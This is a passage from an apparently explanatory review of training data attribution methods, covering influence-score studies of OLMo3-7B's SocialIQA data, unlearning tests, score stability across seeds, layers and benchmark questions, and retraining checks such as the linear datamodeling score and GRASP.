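Documentation, which covers technical writing and source code, also had a positive average for SocialIQA (+0.44). News articles scored below average for all four. The topics Literature and Social Life were positive only for SocialIQA. In Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), Chakraborty attributes the difference to text rich in dialogue and in social and emotional language. Such text is a plausible source of social reasoning, though half of SocialIQA's top 20 cells were documentation, structured data and similar formal text.

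### A very small cell with a very large score

The most striking number is the +16.0 for customer-support pages about literature. The cell has about 34,000 documents in the labelled corpus, or 0.003% of the total, and ranks 564th of the 576 cells by number of tokens. Matlin and colleagues scored 10,000 of its documents, which averaged 245 words. They describe the text as short questions and answers from book clubs, although WebOrganizer defines Customer Support as troubleshooting guides.

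The high average is unlikely to be due to sampling error, since the cell has 10,000 documents, but it could still come from a small number of websites. Matlin and colleagues removed duplicates by document identifier, which would not catch pages that share a template or repeat the same text under different identifiers. Because the cell is so rare, it could also contain many pages misclassified from much larger categories. Counting the websites and distinct texts in the cell would resolve much of this uncertainty.

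One cell also has a large effect on the overall results. The squares of 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and a score of 16 contributes 256, or 44% of the total. Matlin and colleagues published the separate correlations before the revision, which makes it possible to work out roughly what they would be without this cell:

| Correlation with SocialIQA | All 576 cells | Without the extreme cell |
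|---|---|---|
| MMLU social sciences | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Without the cell, SocialIQA would still differ from the other benchmarks, so the main finding would hold, but the gap would be much smaller. The findings about particular categories depend on the cell even more. Without it, Customer Support's average for SocialIQA falls from +1.07 to about +0.42, roughly the same as Documentation's.

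The effect is larger still on Literature, whose average is 0.91 higher for SocialIQA than for ARC-Challenge. This one cell accounts for 0.75 of the difference. Matlin and colleagues also report that the social and scientific benchmarks differ more on reasoning than on knowledge. They base this on the largest topic difference, which is 0.91 for the reasoning pair and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. Without the extreme cell, the largest reasoning difference would be 0.67, for Travel, and the contrast would nearly disappear.

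All these averages weight every cell equally. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the cells by token count, larger technical and tutorial cells contributed most to SocialIQA. Book-club pages may be unusually helpful per document, but there are too few of them to account for much of what the model learned.

The preference for conversational text looks more like a feature of SocialIQA than of social reasoning in general. Matlin and colleagues also scored the same documents for tests of moral judgement, negotiation, social bias and theory of mind (working out what other people believe, want or feel). On these tests, the cells that most consistently helped were documentation, legal notices and academic writing, and several of them helped just as much on the science benchmarks.

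The book-club cell scored above average on all six of the main additional tests. But it also ranked first for the justice questions in ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. The model got 42.6% of those questions right, when guessing would give 50%, so the cell can hardly have supported an ability to answer them. Its high score may partly be because its documents resemble the questions in wording or format.

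### What unlearning can show

Pretraining OLMo3-7B again without some of its documents would take too much compute, so Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model to do worse on chosen text. For each of the 24 topics, they made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest scores for a benchmark. For comparison, they made it unlearn randomly chosen documents from the same topic. Repeating each run with three random seeds gave 72 pairs per benchmark.

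At each step, the unlearning method lowers the model's loss on text to keep and raises it on text to forget, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Training normally stops once the chosen documents are as hard for the model to predict as shuffled versions of them. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the high-scoring documents than after unlearning the random ones.

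| Benchmark | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.3 to +2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, on which the original model scored 80.3%, the effect is small but fairly clear. It remains statistically significant in a stricter test that averages the three runs for each topic (p = 0.022). The evidence for MMLU STEM is weak, and there is no clear effect for MMLU social sciences. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones, but both had almost no effect, so the result is weak evidence either way.

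The two groups of documents may also have differed in size. The June version of the study describes them as equal, but the data page published with the revision, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 200 high-scoring documents and 1,000 random ones. HCAI-Lab presents this as a tougher comparison, since unlearning the smaller group did more damage. But unlearning a small group can also mean repeating each document more often, so without equal groups it isn't obvious which one has the advantage.

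A more basic limitation is that unlearning a document differs from never having trained on it. An unlearning step is a training step in reverse, so it changes the target function by about −η times the document's gradient-similarity score, where η is the step size. Unlearning a document with a high score should therefore reduce the likelihood of the correct answers, even if the document was never in the training data. This result is not guaranteed, because TrackStar corrects and rescales the gradients and unlearning takes many steps. But a successful test mainly confirms that the scores identify text whose gradients are connected to the benchmark in the finished model, and does not show that the model learned its social reasoning from that text.

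Ai2 describes the experiment as a test of what would happen if the researchers deleted the data. Actually testing that would require pretraining the model again without the data, and the new model might learn the same skill from other documents. Unlearning can also damage parameters that the model uses for many other tasks.

The comparison also tests how documents rank within a topic, and is much weaker evidence for how the topics rank. When Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, average performance across the four benchmarks fell most for Education & Jobs, although Literature was most closely tied to SocialIQA. Unlearning most topics did no more damage than unlearning documents drawn at random from the whole corpus.

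The influence scores differed most clearly from the unlearning results on ToMBench, a benchmark of theory of mind. Unlearning documents about Social Life reduced accuracy on questions about hints, social blunders and people's motives by about 24 percentage points more than a control run did (95% interval 11 to 38). Unlearning documents about science and technology had no clear effect. This looks like good evidence that social text matters for theory of mind. Yet Social Life, the topic that mattered most, had only a middling influence score for ToMBench, and across the 24 topics the influence scores were almost uncorrelated with the damage from unlearning.

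Evidence is also mixed on whether sorting documents into topics is useful for this purpose. Matlin and colleagues unlearned either high-scoring documents from one topic or the highest-scoring documents from the whole corpus, and measured how much of the damage fell on the intended benchmark. When they tried three promising topics and kept the best, staying within one topic concentrated the damage about twice as well for SocialIQA and 1.5 times as well for MMLU STEM, but did far worse for MMLU social sciences. When they instead chose the topic with the highest-scoring cell, staying within it helped only for SocialIQA, and that advantage disappeared in one version of the comparison.

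### The same test on two more models

The June version covered only OLMo3-7B. For the August revision, Matlin and colleagues repeated the work on Comma v0.1, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed and public-domain text, and on DCLM-Baseline-7B, which has its own large public corpus. The unlearning effect held on both, but which categories were helpful depended on the specific combination of model and corpus.

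The first result makes it less likely that the effect on SocialIQA was an accident of one model. But it has the same limitation as the original test, since high-scoring documents should tend to do more damage in any model whose gradients the method measures well. The second result matters more for conclusions about data. If social reasoning depended on a particular kind of writing, that kind should score highly in all three corpora. Since the models and the corpora changed together, we can't tell which caused the differences. The same label may also cover different text in each corpus, and a cell as small and odd as the book-club pages is especially likely to change.

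The OLMo3-7B map is therefore a poor guide to what another developer should collect. Ai2 likewise cautions against treating the study as a simple recipe for improving social reasoning by adding literature. A developer with a different corpus would need a new map. The original analysis took about 37,000 hours of H200 processor time, including 20,000 to compute the document gradients.

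## Whether the same data gets the same score again

Matlin and colleagues' map of helpful categories changed when they used another model and corpus. Influence scores can also change with much smaller changes, such as a new random start, a new order of the same data, a different choice of layers, or another hundred questions from the same benchmark.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the examples' ranks rather than their scores. It covers the whole ranking, so it can be high even when the top changes a lot. If the scores from two runs follow a bell curve and have a rank correlation of 0.85, the top 1% from each run will share slightly less than half of their examples. The Jaccard index compares top lists directly, by dividing the number of examples on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 with 50 examples in common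 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

### The dispute about fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence scores with the results of retraining. The smallest networks classified the flowers in Iris, a dataset of 150 examples. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between scores and retraining was 0.97. Without it, the curvature matrix needed damping before it could be inverted, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations. On several datasets, the scores were much more accurate for some test examples than for others.

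Basu and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted the results of retraining. They did not test whether a second run would give the same scores, though the paper's title is easy to misread that way.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspect the earlier result came from a lack of statistical testing. But accuracy still dropped sharply on larger image networks, so their results narrow the original finding but don't overturn it.

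They also question how both groups measured the true effect of removing an example. Both groups dropped the example and continued training the already trained network. For a network that classified handwritten digits, the test loss jumped during this step. The network had apparently left its original minimum, so the measured change included the effect of moving to a different solution. Rank correlation did not fully show the problem. It was 0.85 for both this network and a small Iris network, although the predicted changes matched the measured ones only for Iris.

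### Random starts and shuffled data

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores are repeatable. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two images of one class. One image got a high influence score when it came early in the first run, but a much lower score when it came later in the second. They also used the average Jaccard index to measure how much the examples selected by each method overlapped across several random seeds. The overlap was low for influence functions, TRAK and TracIn.

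A score can change between runs without being wrong. The early image may really have contributed more in the first run, so each score could be correct for its own run. But it would be a mistake to treat either score as a fixed property of the image.

Panda and colleagues show that averaging over many runs can discard information a developer needs. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is 0.1 points for both. A developer who will train once and wants a dependable gain should remove the first. A developer who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because the chance of getting the 1-point gain at least once is 88%. The right way to rank examples with random effects therefore depends on how the developer will use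 the ranking.

Panda and colleagues define influence through a hypothesis test. A coin flip decides whether to leave an example out of training, and an observer who sees only the trained model's loss on a test question guesses whether the example was included. The example's influence is how easily the observer can tell. If the loss varies widely between runs and the example changes it only slightly, the guesses will be little better than chance, so the example's influence is low.

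The observer can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is deciding that the example was missing when it was present, and a miss is the reverse. Lowering the rate of false alarms, α, generally raises the rate of misses, β, and the curve that relates them describes the example's influence completely. Two such curves can cross, which is why the examples have no natural order. But if the losses in the two cases follow bell curves with the same spread, a single number describes the whole curve:

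μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and μ is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an observer would detect the removal of an example about 26% of the time if μ = 1 and about 84% of the time if μ = 2.64. Panda and colleagues argue that training consists of so many similar steps that the curve approaches this form, much as sums of random numbers approach a bell curve. Examples can then be ranked by μ.

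Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs per example, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single run. At many points during training, it measures the gradient similarity between the test question and a random batch that includes the example, and does the same for a batch without it. It subtracts the corresponding values from an auxiliary model to reduce the dependence between successive measurements. It then estimates μ from how well a threshold separates the two sets of values, choosing the threshold that gives the largest estimate. The measurements come from different moments in one run, so they sample other random starts and data orders only indirectly.

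To test f-INE on a language model, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset and trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarities. f-INE's scores also varied less across three random seeds, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) 64% lower than that of LESS.

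The better detection rate is good evidence for f-INE, but the 64% is harder to interpret. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in three runs have a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Adding 1 to every score in the dataset would reduce that coefficient to 0.01 without changing any ranking. LESS averages values that are often close to zero, whereas f-INE picks the largest value over many thresholds, so some of the improvement may come from the scale of the scores. The rank correlation between seeds would show whether it does.

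### Predicting a distribution of models

Training on the same data can produce many different models, so Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study how removing an example changes the distribution of a measurement over those models. The change can be in the mean, the variance, or the whole shape. They measure changes in shape with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

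These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. In a network that classified handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find examples whose removal would make the output more consistent while changing its mean little, and retraining confirmed this. The usual influence score does not measure this effect on consistency, so a developer who wants repeatable results could use scores that do.

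To predict the new distribution, they train several models on the full data and shift each one's parameters by its own estimated response to the removal. They also prove, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum, that influence functions can supply these shifts. Under certain conditions, the exact derivative through a long training run approaches the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. On data about the strength of concrete, the correlation between predictions from the exact derivative and from the influence function reached about 90% late in training. The proof still requires training to settle into a minimum, and developers of language models usually stop before that happens.

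This framework gives a different explanation for results like those of Basu and colleagues. One example in a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so comparing individual runs mostly measures noise. If the effect is a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, a standard test would need about 157,000 runs with the example and as many without it to detect the effect 80% of the time. Noise in the retraining also limits how accurate a method can appear. If the results of two retrainings after the same removals have a correlation of 0.25, even perfect predictions of the average effects would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the results of either retraining.

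Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore call removing single examples a noisy test and see no basic conflict between it and influence functions. They show that common methods approximate the distribution after such a removal well, but this is weak evidence because a method that predicted no change would also be close. Their experiment that removed a larger group of examples from the concrete data is more convincing, because the retrained models were closer to the predicted distribution than to the original one, both in their average outputs and in Wasserstein distance.

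### Layers and curvature settings

Scores for the same trained model can also differ depending on which layers researchers use to compute them. Large models have too many parameters for some methods, so researchers often compute gradients in only some layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared different choices of layers on four language models of up to seven billion parameters. They mislabelled some training examples, fine-tuned each model, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and fine-tuned again. They repeated each setup with ten random seeds.

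Scores were similar among layers in the same group (early, middle or late) but only weakly correlated between groups. With Mistral 7B, the best choice of layers generally gave 10–15% higher accuracy after filtering than the worst, which was usually the final classification layer. Early and middle attention layers tended to work best in the larger models. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, no choice of layers did better than removing examples at random.

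When groups of layers give conflicting scores, the result depends on how the researcher combines them. Adding up the raw scores gives most weight to layers with large gradients, and opposite scores cancel. Vitel and Chhabra also tried a voting rule. For each layer and test question, the lowest-ranked training example gets k votes, the next gets k − 1, and so on. On Mistral, voting often improved the filtering and moved one method that used only the classification layer from twelfth place to joint first. Whether a layer appears informative can therefore depend as much on the voting or averaging rule as on the layer. The rule could also affect category scores, particularly for methods that leave out some layers, as Grosse and colleagues did with attention.

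The effect of curvature settings is less clear. On the Iris dataset, where the full curvature matrix was small enough to invert exactly, Basu and colleagues found that an approximate inverse made the scores only slightly less accurate. The loss was greater in deeper networks. Vitel and Chhabra found that DataInf, which uses a simplified curvature correction, gave similar results to TracIn, which uses no curvature, in the later layers. Cosine similarity, which normalises the gradients, gave different results from both, so in that comparison normalisation seems to have changed the ranking more than curvature did.

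### Different benchmark questions

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, show how much the choice of questions can matter. They scored fine-tuning examples for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones. Their target was a simplified model of refusal that uses 75 features of the language model's internal activity, with one weight per feature, to predict how likely the language model is to refuse a prompt. An example's score measures whether one training step on it would strengthen or weaken the pattern of weights.

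Fitting the simplified model to two sets of harmful prompts, with 5,326 and 3,986 prompts, gave similar rankings of the 200 examples. The rank correlation was 0.86. The two top-50 lists shared 40 examples (a Jaccard index of 0.67), while two random lists would share about 12 or 13. But the two sets of prompts overlapped heavily, so this was an easy test. Each ranking correlated less well, at 0.63 to 0.72, with the ranking from a set in which half the prompts were harmless.

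Smaller samples gave much less stable results. Habibi and colleagues drew three sets of 2,000 harmful prompts and compared the five features with the largest weights in the simplified model. Any two sets had two to four of these features in common (a Jaccard index of 0.25 to 0.67). The scores of the training examples changed as well. Depending on the set, refusals of harmful requests scored on average anywhere from 1.04 standard deviations below harmless answers to 0.20 above them.

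That comparison of two category means changed sign even with thousands of prompts. Ordinary influence scores may be more stable, since the prompts in this method determine both the weights and how each training step changes them. But 2,000 prompts is twenty times the number of questions Kou and colleagues used for each benchmark.

Using more benchmark questions can make the rankings more consistent. Suppose two separate sets of 100 questions give rankings that correlate at 0.5, and that each question adds its own independent error. The correlation would then be 0.67 for sets of 200 questions, 0.80 for sets of 400 and 0.90 for sets of 900. Many benchmarks don't have that many questions.

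### Other models and other sizes

A developer may want to use scores from one model to choose data for another, perhaps because the second is too large to score. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked the same fine-tuning examples for four models. The target function was the likelihood of declining to answer 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They note that score sizes are not comparable across checkpoints, because the gradients and curvature differ, so they compared the 1,600 examples at each end of the rankings. Each group of 1,600 is 2.5% of the data, so two random groups of that size would share about 2.5% of their examples.

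OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, which belong to the same family, shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones, far more than expected by chance, but more than half of each list differed. Gemma3-4B was more unusual, because between 12.5% and 15.2% of the examples in its bottom list were in the top lists of the other three models, five or six times as many as expected by chance. These examples were scored as harmful for Gemma but helpful for the other models.

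Luo and colleagues then tested whether OLMo2-1B's ranking was useful for the other three models. They took examples from either end of the ranking and replaced the responses with ones that either declined to answer or attempted an answer. After fine-tuning, this generally changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting random examples did. Sometimes it worked better than using a model's own ranking.

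A small model can therefore find examples worth rewriting in a larger model's data. The result is weaker evidence that the scores themselves transfer. Many examples at both ends of the ranking concerned unanswerable questions, so rewriting them could help whether the original responses had helped or harmed. A category's mean score, however, depends on the signs of the individual scores, and those signs differed for Gemma.

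The effects of whole datasets are more consistent across model sizes. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text, including single sources such as Wikipedia and mixtures chosen by selection methods. On most of their six test sets, the collections that led to a low loss in small models also did so in the largest model. This held even for models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less computing to train than the largest, and in some cases when the small models' answers were no better than guesses.

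Agreement was weaker on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, especially for the smallest models. On SQuAD it was also poor for many individual questions. The ten collections were very different, so their effects were probably easier to rank than those of two similar categories within a corpus.

Khaddaj and colleagues directly compared attribution scores only for image classifiers. They used TRAK scores from networks of different sizes to predict how the largest network would perform after training on random subsets of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. The most helpful images were also often the same across network sizes. But with correlations this low, two sets of scores can predict equally well while disagreeing about most examples. If the errors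 in the two sets were independent, the correlation between the sets would be only about 0.04.

### Training data with a known origin

Most of these studies change one thing at a time and don't compare the stability of single scores with that of category scores. *From Behavior to Provenance* compares the two, using 5,000 classification tasks generated by a program as training data. The program recorded how it made each task, including any missing values, hidden causes, changes between training and test data, or shortcuts (misleading patterns that appear to predict the answer). Because the categories come from this record, they have no labelling errors, unlike those of web pages.

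Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues trained a small model on these tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They scored the tasks with four methods, then removed some of the tasks and retrained the model from scratch for the same number of steps. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence-function scores lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random selections, and removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003.

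Stability here means the average rank correlation between versions of the scores computed with different random seeds and checkpoints. It was calculated first for single tasks and then for the mean scores of the mechanisms that generated them. The removal columns in the table show how much more ROC-AUC fell after removing high-scoring tasks than after removing random ones.

| Method | Removal, all tasks | Removal, shortcut tasks only | Enrichment of shortcuts in the top 5% | Stability of single tasks | Stability of mechanisms |
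|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | +0.008 | +0.030 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | +0.002 | +0.023 | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | +0.001 | +0.008 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal activity | −0.005 | −0.002 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The first removal column covers 10% of the tasks. Removing the top 10% by influence function did slightly less damage than removing the top 5%, and the difference from random removal was also smaller. For TracIn and TRAK, that difference was less than the standard deviation among the random selections at 5%, so this experiment can't show that either method beat chance on the full set.

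Averaging by mechanism made every method modestly more stable. For influence functions, the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.91. The comparison is rough because one ranking has 5,000 entries and the other has one per mechanism. Some versions also came from different checkpoints, which may resemble one another more than separate training runs do.

When the target was the model's behaviour on data with a shortcut, TracIn put the most shortcut tasks near the top, but removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest did more damage than removing TracIn's. So a method that finds more examples of the expected category can still be worse at finding the ones that matter. The most stable method, influence functions, was also the one that retraining supported best. But similarity of internal activity had a stability of 0.70, and the tasks it ranked highest mattered less than random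 ones.

Over the full ranking, the scores identified the matching mechanism only moderately well. A task with the mechanism had a 0.55 to 0.62 probability of outscoring one without it, where 0.5 is chance. When Bouadi and colleagues made the problems in the test data more severe, the scores of the matching mechanisms tended to rise, with a rank correlation of at least 0.63 between severity and score. Some of these comparisons may have had only four levels of severity, in which case a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

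### The limit of averaging

Averaging scores by category removes some errors but not others. Suppose each document's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, and all documents in the category also share an error with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the error in a mean over n documents is then

√(10²/n + 1²)

The total error is 1.41 with 100 documents. With 10,000 documents, the independent part falls to 0.1 but the total is still about 1, so scoring a hundred times as many documents reduces the error by less than a third.

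The choice of benchmark questions is one source of shared error, because it affects every document's score through the vector v = H⁻¹∇f. If another draw of questions changes v by δ, the score of a document with gradient g changes by −δᵀg, and the category's mean score changes by −δᵀḡ, where ḡ is the average gradient of its documents. Scoring more documents makes the estimate of ḡ more precise but doesn't change δ. A new training run changes both v and the documents' gradients.

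Error bars on a category mean are usually estimated by resampling its documents and measuring how much the mean varies. In this example, resampling 10,000 documents from one run would give a standard error of about 0.1 and a 95% interval of roughly ±0.2, but the correct interval is about ±2. Two categories whose means differ by 1 would therefore appear clearly different, even though the gap could easily be due to the run or the questions. Only errors that affect one category more than the other distort this comparison, because an error that shifts both equally cancels.

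If the shared error comes from the training run, it is better to use more runs and score fewer documents in each. Scoring 1,000 documents in one run gives a total error of 1.05, while scoring a different 100 in each of ten runs gives a total error of 0.45. Ten runs may be feasible for fine-tuning but are rarely possible for pretraining. Variation between questions is much easier to measure because it doesn't require training another model. A researcher who has saved the training gradients can split the benchmark in half, compute the category means for each half, and check whether the same categories have the highest means in both.

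## Whether scores predict what retraining does

If the same categories of training data rank highest in both halves of a benchmark, the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of questions. But it may still fail to predict what would happen if a developer trained without one of those categories. To test this, researchers train many models on different parts of the data and compare the results with the scores' predictions.

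### The linear datamodeling score

Most of these comparisons use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often about 100, each with the same number of examples. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to get a prediction. They then train a model on the subset and measure the target function. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements:

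LDS = corr( rank of Σ I(zᵢ), rank of f(θ_S) )

The sum is over the examples in subset S, θ_S are the parameters after training on S, and the correlation is computed across the subsets. Researchers usually calculate one LDS per query and report the average.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, found that predictions and results together roughly follow a two-dimensional bell curve. On that assumption, an LDS translates into the quality of a developer's decisions:

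| LDS | Chance of picking the better of two random subsets | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 91% |

The last column is for a developer who trains on whichever of many candidate subsets has the best predicted result. It gives the average improvement over a random subset, as a share of the improvement from choosing the subset that is actually best. With an LDS of 0.1, the scores are barely better than a coin flip at picking the better of two subsets. An LDS of 0.4 is useful to someone who makes many such choices and can accept getting a third of them wrong. At 0.9, most mistakes involve subsets with similar results.

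Training randomness also lowers the LDS, by an amount that Vary and colleagues work out:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of training runs averaged for each subset. λ is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. It was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With one run per subset, perfect predictions would therefore score only about 0.48 for the image classifier and 0.85 for GPT-2. With five runs, they would score 0.77 and 0.96. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for rank correlation.)

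In the GPT-2 test, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.464 with five runs per subset. Correcting for noise would raise this to only about 0.48, so most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 comes from errors in the scores. Vary and colleagues also found that two runs per subset are enough to estimate λ. This let them reproduce the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer training runs.

Even a high LDS is weak evidence that category scores are reliable, because random subsets hardly vary in their mix of categories. If a category has 1,000 of 100,000 examples, a random half of the data will nearly always contain between 450 and 550 of them. The LDS therefore tests small changes in many categories at once, whereas a developer who acts on a category score may remove all 1,000 examples. The test in the study of tabular data, which removed the highest-scoring examples, is closer to that decision. *Exploring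 Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) includes a similar test, the brittleness test, which counts how many of the most influential examples researchers have to remove before a prediction flips.

### Removing two values at once

The example with the training values 1, 2 and 6 shows how removing a group can have a different effect from removing its members one at a time. Training on all three gives θ = 3, and f is highest at θ = 4. The scores predict that removing 1 raises f by 0.67 and removing 2 raises it by 0.33, so removing both should raise it by 1.0. But training on 6 alone gives θ = 6, and f falls from −0.5 to −2.

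| Values removed | Predicted change in f | True change in f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1.00 | −1.50 |
| 1 and 6 | −0.33 | −1.50 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.67 | −4.00 |

More accurate scores for the single values would not solve the problem, because the true effects of removing 1 and 2 separately, +0.5 and +0.375, still add up to a gain. Both values pull θ below its best position, 4, so removing either one moves θ closer to it. But once 1 is gone, θ is already at 4, and 2 becomes helpful because it is the only value that keeps θ from rising further.

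The LDS for these three removals is 0.87, even though the prediction for the first has the wrong sign. The LDS compares subsets of the same size with each other, not with the full dataset, so it can be high even when the scores are wrong about whether removing a group is better than keeping all the data.

Something similar happens with text. If two documents teach the same fact, removing one may make no difference, while removing both loses the fact. The two individual effects would then add up to zero, even though removing the pair has an effect. If a question requires two facts, each found only in a different document, removing either document makes the model fail, so the sum counts the same loss twice.

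In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a task with both kinds of dependence. Each question is a chain of simple operations, such as starting from 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3. They divided the training data into 24 groups, some of which taught the same operation, and trained a small transformer from scratch on each of many combinations. From 1,024 results, they fitted a linear datamodel with one score per group. Its normalised squared error on new combinations was 0.669, where always predicting the average would normally give about 1. A datamodel that allowed for interactions between groups had an error of 0.071.

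The linear datamodel was fitted to real training results, so its large error comes mainly from adding the scores up, not from approximating gradients or curvature. The gap was smaller when Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a more ordinary task, with examples about sport and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation between subsets, and a single model with interactions explained 67%. The error from adding scores therefore depends on how much the data overlaps and on whether a task requires several pieces of knowledge together.

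### Adding pairs of examples to the formula

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, extend the influence function to groups by including the curvature of the target function. The estimated change in f when a group is removed becomes

∇f(θ)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ, where δ = (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ)

Here δ is the estimated movement of the parameters, H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and the sum runs over the group. The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. Expanding the second term gives a term for every pair of examples, so the estimate can account for overlap between two examples. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other, because together they mark the boundary between the classes.

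When we remove 1 and 2, δ is 1, the slope of f is 1 and its second derivative is −1. The estimate is 1 − ½ = 0.5, which is closer to the true −1.5 than the original 1.0 but still has the wrong sign. The remaining error comes from δ, because θ actually moves by 3. Using δ = 3 in the formula gives the correct answer, 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. Removing two thirds of the data is an extreme case, and δ would be more accurate if we removed a small part of a large dataset.

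They tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They deliberately made each group from similar examples, which categories also usually contain. The correlation between the summed scores and the results of retraining ranged from strong on one dataset of handwritten digits to nearly zero on the harder datasets. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the summed scores. None of the models was a language model, so the test shows that summing can fail badly for similar examples, but not how often it fails for categories of text.

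### GRASP and pretraining data

Min and colleagues ran one of the few retraining tests on pretraining data. They drew 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models with 50 million parameters on different subsets. They then compared the models' losses on five benchmarks with the predictions of four methods, including their own, GRASP.

GRASP adds a penalty for similar documents to the usual sum of scores. Write uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ) for the direction associated with document i, and suppose that one step of size η moves the parameters against the sum of these directions. If the curvature of f is never greater than β, the step raises f by at least

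η Σ I(zᵢ) − (βη²/2) ‖Σ uᵢ‖²

Suppose two documents each have a uᵢ of length 1. The squared length of the sum is 4 if the two vectors point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite, so near-copies get the largest penalty. Min and colleagues can't calculate β or store the full directions for a large corpus. GRASP instead represents each document by two lists of 64 numbers and sets the weights of the penalty terms using measured training results from development tasks. The formula describes a single step, so only retraining can show whether the penalty works for a whole training run.

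| Benchmark | BM25 | TRAK | TracIn | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.051 | 0.118 | 0.174 | 0.361 |

With TracIn's average correlation, a developer choosing between two subsets would be right about 56% of the time. GRASP's measured rate was 62%. Both figures are for whole benchmarks, and predictions for single questions were worse. On SciQ, GRASP's average correlation per question was 0.22, compared with 0.42 for the whole benchmark.

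GRASP had an advantage because its weights came from retraining results, which TRAK and TracIn don't use. But when Min and colleagues set the weights on one benchmark and tested them on another, GRASP's correlations were 0.30 to 0.33, still higher than those of the other methods on the same benchmarks.

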